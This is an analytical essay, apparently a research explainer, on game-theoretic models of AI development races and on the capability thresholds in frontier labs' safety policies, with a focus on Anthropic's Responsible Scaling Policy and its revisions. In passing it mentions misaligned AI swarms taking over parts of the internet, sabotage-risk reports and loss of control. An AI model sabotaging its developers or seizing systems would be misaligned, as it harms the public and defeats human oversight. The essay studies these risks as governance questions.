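The model leaves out the shape of the risk curve almost entirely. The chance of catastrophe is either zero or 15 percent, depending on a policy choice, and capability doesn't affect it. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option, in which a state spends more on safety but keeps developing AI. They also expect pauses to be harder to sustain with more players.

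### When danger depends on safety effort

An older model leads to a gloomier conclusion. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes teams that trade safety for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's enmity, e, ranges from 0, if it doesn't mind a rival winning safely, to 1, if it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

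If every team knows the others' capability, the leading team can set its safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If it went higher, the second team would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent if enmity is 1, 60 percent if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 0.2. If two hostile teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions.

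In this model, risk falls in a straight line as safety effort rises. It doesn't depend on how powerful the AI is, so there is no dangerous level of capability for rivals to avoid together. A comfortable lead or low enmity between rivals protects people instead.

In Armstrong's model, knowing more about rivals can also increase the danger, because a team that learns it is nearly level has reason to cut corners. Each team chooses only once, so it can only use the information to compete. Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps, because the firms in their model choose repeatedly and can make their restraint depend on what they see each other doing. Real developers can also respond to each other, but the more likely a single breakthrough is to decide the race, the more their position resembles that of Armstrong's teams.

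### What has to be true besides sharpness

The results for threshold games apply to AI only under certain conditions, and a sharp risk curve doesn't guarantee any of them. The first is that a developer must stand to lose more from a disaster than it gains by going ahead. A company that counts only its own profits can lose no more than its own value, whether the disaster bankrupts it or kills everyone.

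Whether developers hold back also depends on who bears the loss and whether restraint would prevent it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how a shared catastrophe can fail to deter anyone. Suppose someone is certain to deploy a dangerous AI that has a 20 percent chance of ruining everyone. The first developer to deploy gets an 80 percent chance of the prize, and the second gets nothing. Both face the same risk of ruin whoever goes first, so making ruin ten times worse wouldn't change either developer's decision.

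Tan contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Their players decide before the race begins, when restraint can still prevent the disaster, while Tan's players assume that the rival will go ahead. Both results can be right, and which applies depends on whether a developer believes its own decision could change the outcome.

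A third condition is that rivals have a reasonably similar idea of where the danger rises and see each other's progress soon enough to react. The last is that being ahead brings only a limited gain. In the climate experiments, a player who gave too little kept some money but didn't take any from the others. An AI company that breaks an agreement may also win its rivals' customers, and a state may expect lasting military superiority. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger α raises both cutoffs, so it takes more danger to make anyone slow down.

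### The case that these conditions don't hold today

Governments don't seem to think the danger outweighs the prize. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he saw AI as a contest with China, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind. China called the US companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

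American law may also prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down. Within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that such an agreement would break antitrust law. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. But in most of these models, a company does worst by slowing down alone, because it gives up its position while its rivals keep racing. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption, but the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

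The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its safety commitments as voluntary. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before from speeding up.

No one knows where the danger begins, either. The developers might therefore hold back less than their enthusiasm for pacing suggests, like the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, who gave far less than they had pledged when the threshold was uncertain.

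### The case that they might

The potential loss could become so large and close that even purely self-interested companies take it seriously. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI models could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company whose models did that could face ruin long before extinction became a concern, and that prospect would deter it more than a catastrophe it expected a rival to cause anyway. Tan proposes making developers legally liable for such harm and sharing the winner's profits so that coming second is less damaging.

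Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since. This is fairly weak evidence about what states will do, since the US government has still rejected a slowdown. But Gold (2026) notes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. American policy may therefore be easier to change than the idea of a race between the two countries would suggest.

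Faster safety research would reduce both the danger itself and what a firm gives up by pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant hazard of 0.3, firms that could previously only race would then be able to pace.

Developers also have an advantage over the nearly 200 countries that negotiate about the climate. Only a handful of companies are near the frontier, so each has fewer rivals to trust and watch. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six signatories of the accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. These promises are voluntary too, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. If the companies also let the auditors report how fast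 unreleased models were improving, each could check whether its rivals were slowing down.

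## Do capability thresholds in safety policies assume that danger comes in levels?

Rival developers can hold each other to a limit only if they agree where it is. The largest AI companies' safety policies already include some candidates, called capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the companies promise stronger safeguards. Because these policies are set out in levels, they seem to assume that danger rises in steps. If it rises smoothly instead, the thresholds might be arbitrary, or they might still be useful in the way that speed limits are.

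### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea behind these policies in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a specific capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire.

His main example is a model that can advise people on making chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious user with a college education, no specialist experience, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. The developer may then offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must make it highly unlikely that terrorists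 could steal the model's weights. A developer that can't do both shouldn't deploy the model or even store it. A second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggested tripwires for other dangers.

Karnofsky thinks people who disagree about the future can agree on such promises. Someone who expects dangerous models soon gets safeguards soon, and someone who thinks they'll never come gives up little beyond the cost of testing. A tripwire also gives test designers something definite to test for and managers a deadline for the safeguards. He saw the first policies as prototypes for regulation, and didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits.

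In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including nine whose policies include capability thresholds.

### The companies' tiers

The table gives short definitions from three policies. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording comes from METR's quotations in December 2025. Anthropic's wording comes from the version that took effect in July 2026, which was the newest listed when its policy page was last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

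| Policy | Threshold | Definition | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High | Abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" | Safeguards before release, and security during development |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Critical | Abilities that could plausibly create a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm" | Safeguards during development, even if OpenAI plans no release |
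| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Critical capability level | A level at which unprotected models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | Safeguards against theft and misuse |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Four thresholds, one of them for novel weapons | AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Anthropic's own planned safeguards, and a recommended standard for the whole industry |

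Each company applies its thresholds separately to each kind of danger. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High under OpenAI's framework if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind has critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment.

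Laws and codes have adopted the same structure. SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish the thresholds they use, and lets them have several tiers. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A signatory whose model reaches its top tier must therefore add a higher one, whether or not the risk jumps at that point.

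### Real steps or practical lines

A tier could mark a real change in danger, so that a model just above the line is much more dangerous than one just below it. Or it could be a practical line drawn on a continuous risk. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a practical line, since a driver doing 51 is hardly more dangerous than one doing 49.

Radiation limits are a clear case of the second kind. The International Commission on Radiological Protection assumes that any dose carries some risk, yet it recommends limiting workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, and the public to 1 millisievert a year. A millisievert does the same damage to either group. The limits differ because workers are paid for the risk and employers monitor their doses. A limit can therefore be reasonable without marking the point where danger begins.

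OpenAI's High threshold covers an increase in dangers that already exist, which is a matter of degree, while its Critical threshold covers a new kind of danger. Google DeepMind defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by some route. If DeepMind has identified that set correctly, a model that lacks one of the abilities cannot complete the route, just as an intruder who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to steal data gets none. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold has a similar logic. Anthropic treats scarce expertise as the main barrier to such weapons, so the threshold depends on whether a model could replace that expertise.

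Other definitions make sense only as lines on a continuous scale. A model that gives a terrorist a 9 percent chance of success would still be dangerous, but it would fall below Karnofsky's suggested threshold of 10 percent. Microsoft grades its models' abilities as low, medium, high or critical. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), AI counts as able to replace the company's researchers if it could do so at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

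In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It had planned to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, but dropped the plan because models don't necessarily reach the thresholds for different dangers at the same time. A model might reach the biological threshold long before the one for automated research. Anthropic's statement doesn't imply that danger rises continuously, since each danger could still have a sharp threshold of its own.

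### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

If tiers are practical lines, companies need a way to decide where to draw them. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose starting from a risk threshold, an explicit limit on acceptable risk. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. It would then work out which capabilities would bring the risk to that limit and use those as its capability thresholds.

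Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies base most of their decisions on capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to use directly. Companies would use risk thresholds to justify where they set the capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators, not companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

The two logistic curves from the first section, both centred on a score of 50, show how much the shape of the risk matters. Their figures are calculated from the formula.

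| | Wide curve (w = 10) | Narrow curve (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at which risk reaches 1% | 4 | 47.7 |
| Score at which risk reaches 10% | 28 | 48.9 |
| Risk one point below the 10% line | 9% | 1.5% |
| Risk three points above the 10% line | 13% | 98% |

On the narrow curve, someone who accepts a 1 percent risk and someone who accepts 10 percent would set their capability thresholds about one point apart, so they could agree on a threshold without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. On the wide curve, their thresholds would be 24 points apart, so they would first have to agree on an acceptable risk.

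The Seoul commitments asked for thresholds at which risks become "intolerable", but companies mainly described capabilities instead. Anthropic's current policy sets no number for acceptable risk. Anterola and colleagues' expected-harm model is one attempt to connect capabilities to risk, though it could not do so for biological weapons.

### Safety buffers

A developer that waits until a model has clearly crossed a threshold has waited too long, since tests are imprecise and safeguards take time to build. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that the model is fairly near the threshold.

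Buffers are more valuable when danger comes in levels. If a developer aims for the capability level where risk is 10 percent and overshoots by three points, its risk rises to 13 percent on the wide curve and 98 percent on the narrow one. A buffer may therefore prevent a catastrophe on the narrow curve, while on the wide curve it is little more than a stricter risk threshold.

The tests in Anthropic's first policy were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. In 2024 the company admitted that it could not confidently predict such a buffer, and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to provide one. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly (log of policy changes, Anthropic 2026). The 2024 revision replaced the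 factor of six with informal estimates of how much further progress would improve a model's results.

A fixed buffer also gives less time as progress speeds up. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate that Anthropic's policy uses as an illustration. A sixfold increase then takes almost ten months. If progress doubles in speed, to 81-fold a year, the same increase takes less than five. A developer that needs six months to install its safeguards would have them ready in time at the first rate but not at the second.

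### How Anthropic's safety levels worked out

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models.

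In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the levels would force its own teams to build safeguards in time and encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. It also hoped the levels would create moments of agreement. Once a model could help someone make a biological weapon from start to finish, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too.

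The first revision, in October 2024, made the system of levels less rigid. ASLs now referred only to sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. Anthropic also stopped treating autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for ASL-3. It had chosen that trigger while still working out what the threats were, and now thought that the level of ability it had specified did not justify such strong protections. Reaching that level would instead prompt further tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards.

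The same revision required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold, rather than rely on a fixed set of tests to reveal danger. If it couldn't make that case, the uncertainty counted in favour of stronger safeguards.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for some of its models as a precaution, because it was unsure whether they had passed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. The protections included filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that month, still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

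### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". The results of a large laboratory trial it had supported were still unclear, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

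Karnofsky's account of testing explains why such a zone appears. Testing whether a novice can make a weapon is dangerous and slow, so evaluators use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails the easy task almost certainly can't do the hard one, but passing doesn't show that it can.

Suppose models get full marks on the easy tests at a capability of 40, and danger begins at 60. If capability grows by 2 points a month, developers will spend ten months without a clear answer about whether their models are dangerous. A six-month laboratory trial that starts when models reach 40 will finish when the newest model is at 52. The tests would be equally uninformative between 40 and 60 whether the risk rose gradually from 60 or jumped there from zero to certainty.

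A gradual risk would create a second ambiguity. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic training. If help increases smoothly, someone has to decide how much is significant, even if tests measure the help perfectly.

The zone caused political problems. Anthropic could handle its own uncertainty by adding safeguards early, but it could hardly persuade its rivals to accept the expense when it wasn't sure that its own model was dangerous. It gives two other reasons for abandoning the old design, neither of which concerns whether danger comes in levels. The US government had become less interested in safety rules, and the higher levels called for measures that no company could manage alone. For example, the research organisation RAND describes security against top-priority attacks by the most capable states as "currently not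 possible".

### From levels to arguments

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, published on 24 February 2026, separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept capability thresholds but, for future models, dropped the fixed lists of controls attached to them, which the company had found too rigid. Instead, a developer whose model passes a threshold should make a "strong argument" that it has contained the relevant risk. Anthropic recommends this for all developers but says it cannot commit to it unilaterally.

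Anthropic also began publishing risk reports every three to six months. Each report has to cover the danger that remains after safeguards, whether the company thinks it has crossed any thresholds, and whether the benefits of its models justify the risk. A rating in words can show changes between thresholds. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that recent cybersecurity incidents led to August's increase in the misalignment rating, from "very low" to "low".

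Many people cared more about what the revision removed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as dropping a pledge to pause. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise worthless. An Anthropic employee replied in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments.

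Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but these depend on its competitors. If it has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. This is closer to a player's strategy in a coordination game than the old policy, under which Anthropic promised to cooperate whatever others did. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in the case that seems most likely, a close race with careless competitors.

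Now that arguments have replaced fixed controls, people still dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they also dispute whether the case for its safety is good enough. For example, the February risk report rated the danger from automated research as very low, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

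### A threshold for speed

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because part of it concerns the speed of progress. Under the July 2026 policy, there are two ways to meet it. One is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in the overall capabilities of AI. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.
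2. It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or more computing power.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, and readers of version 3.0 were unsure which Anthropic meant. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would need to work roughly four to nine times as fast for better software alone to double the pace, because progress also depends on computing power. Sustaining that pace as ideas became harder to find might now require them to work about ten times as fast. She describes these figures as very uncertain.

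The third condition suggests that Anthropic wants to detect a real change, the point at which improvements in AI start to speed up further improvement. In July the company clarified that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if that pace was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. It wrote that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

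The factor of two is only a proxy for that change, since a one-off gain from better tools could also double the pace, and self-sustaining growth could begin before the pace had doubled. This threshold combines the two readings, because the company thinks there is a real tipping point but can't observe it, so it has set a practical threshold where it hopes the tipping point will be.

### Meeting the threshold by expectation

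In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not reached the doubling but, according to SiliconANGLE, was less confident about this than before. METR later reviewed the report with access to unpublished data. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that the figures in the report's private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already reached the doubling by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

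With normal growth of ninefold a year, a factor of 1.97 means 76-fold growth, while a factor of 2 means 81-fold. The danger is unlikely to differ much between the two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read its findings on the year to October as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Its reasons were the general pace of its progress and the abilities it expected later models to have. Nothing it had seen in its existing models had led it to this conclusion. One day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where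 the company's research is heading and the documentation is about a single model.

Counting expectations gives a company a buffer of time, because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research that caused it. A company that waited for proof would be making safety decisions about work it had already done. In the same series of filings, Anthropic acknowledged that it had failed to identify an earlier acceleration until afterwards.

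The drawback is that outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name any future models or give a size or date for the acceleration. METR saw some of the forecasts but couldn't publish them because of Anthropic's redactions.

It's also unclear what follows from meeting the threshold this way. Anthropic plans to log and monitor all critical AI development at this stage, and says it is still evaluating the implications. Its policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold only because of models it expects to build, this requirement may not apply to any of its current models.

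### Objections that depend on the shape of the risk

The most common complaint about capability thresholds, that they are arbitrary, is true only if risk is continuous, since a real step would give everyone a reason to put the line there. Arbitrariness matters least when the risk curve is gentle. If a company puts its line three points too high on the wide curve, the risk rises by only 3 percentage points. A badly placed line is far more dangerous on a steep curve, but there its position is a mistake rather than an arbitrary choice.

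A more serious problem with gradual risk is that a company using a threshold can overlook the risk below it. On the wide curve, a model one capability point below the 10 percent line still carries a 9 percent risk, and a company that checked only whether it had crossed the line would do nothing about it. On the narrow curve, the risk at that point is 1.5 percent. If danger began with a true jump, there would be no risk below the line.

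Risk reports are a partial answer, because they cover the remaining danger whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. They help less with harms that build up gradually. Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments suit a small number of distinct catastrophes better than risks made up of many small incidents. He thinks people may have to handle those incidents by noticing them and reacting. Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms and Kulveit's gradual disempowerment are risks of this second kind, and a company could contribute to them even if it complied with every threshold in its policy.

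### Objections that depend on measurement

People also argue about cases near a threshold, as in the dispute over 1.97 and 2, mostly because measurement is poor. Speed limits are lines on a continuous risk too, but radar guns settle most arguments about who broke them. A sharp threshold would not have prevented Anthropic's zone of ambiguity, because the company's quick tests couldn't show which side of the line a model was on.

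Better measurement would help, but so would a rule for what to do when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's 2024 rule required it to add safeguards if it couldn't show that a model was far from the threshold, so in May 2025 it could add them without first settling whether the model had crossed it. Anthropic took a similar approach to its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but it found this increasingly hard to show and relied on more subjective judgements than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

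The objection that companies can move their own thresholds would apply even if those thresholds were sharp and well measured. But a move is easier to justify when risk rises smoothly, because nothing obvious changes at the new threshold. Poor measurement also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the move was a mistake.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. Since a revision in 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may provide significant help to such groups but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is worried about. That may be right, since general help is less alarming than replacing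 one of a few hundred specialists, but models that might have crossed the old threshold are now below the new one.

The IPCC moved its lines as well, mostly towards lower temperatures as evidence of danger accumulated. Anthropic has added thresholds for automated research and for help to state weapons programmes, but it has relaxed the ones for autonomous replication and novel weapons. It also publishes a log of every revision, which lets outsiders make this comparison. The log doesn't solve the problem that the company both decides where the lines go and bears the consequences of crossing them.

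### Why draw lines on a smooth curve?

Even if risk rises smoothly with capability, a threshold can force a company to make a decision. A company that promises only to take more care as risk grows never has to act on a particular day. Anthropic credits its policy with making teams treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and it developed filters for weapons-related content to comply with ASL-3. This pressure has limits, though. The burden of meeting ASL-3 was reasonable, but when the higher levels looked impossible to meet alone, Anthropic changed the policy before it reached them.

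Outsiders can also check a definite threshold. METR could report a factor of 1.97 because Anthropic had committed to a number. If the policy had mentioned only "dramatic" progress, the two organisations would have had no specific figures to compare. Numbers can be misleading if the underlying measurement is poor, but they make disagreements visible.

Capability thresholds might also help rivals coordinate, as the known threshold did for the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. But the companies use different baselines, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. OpenAI compares its models' help with weapons to what people could do with the tools of 2021, Anthropic compares help with novel weapons to what was possible with the best AI of 2023, and Google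 DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI.

A proposal from November 2026 would instead base thresholds on shared measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This is an if-then commitment, but companies could adopt the limits as practical lines without believing that danger jumps at a particular loss.

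Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply and wants to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains in the second stage of training, when reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text and in the same units for a common limit to mean the same thing for each of them.
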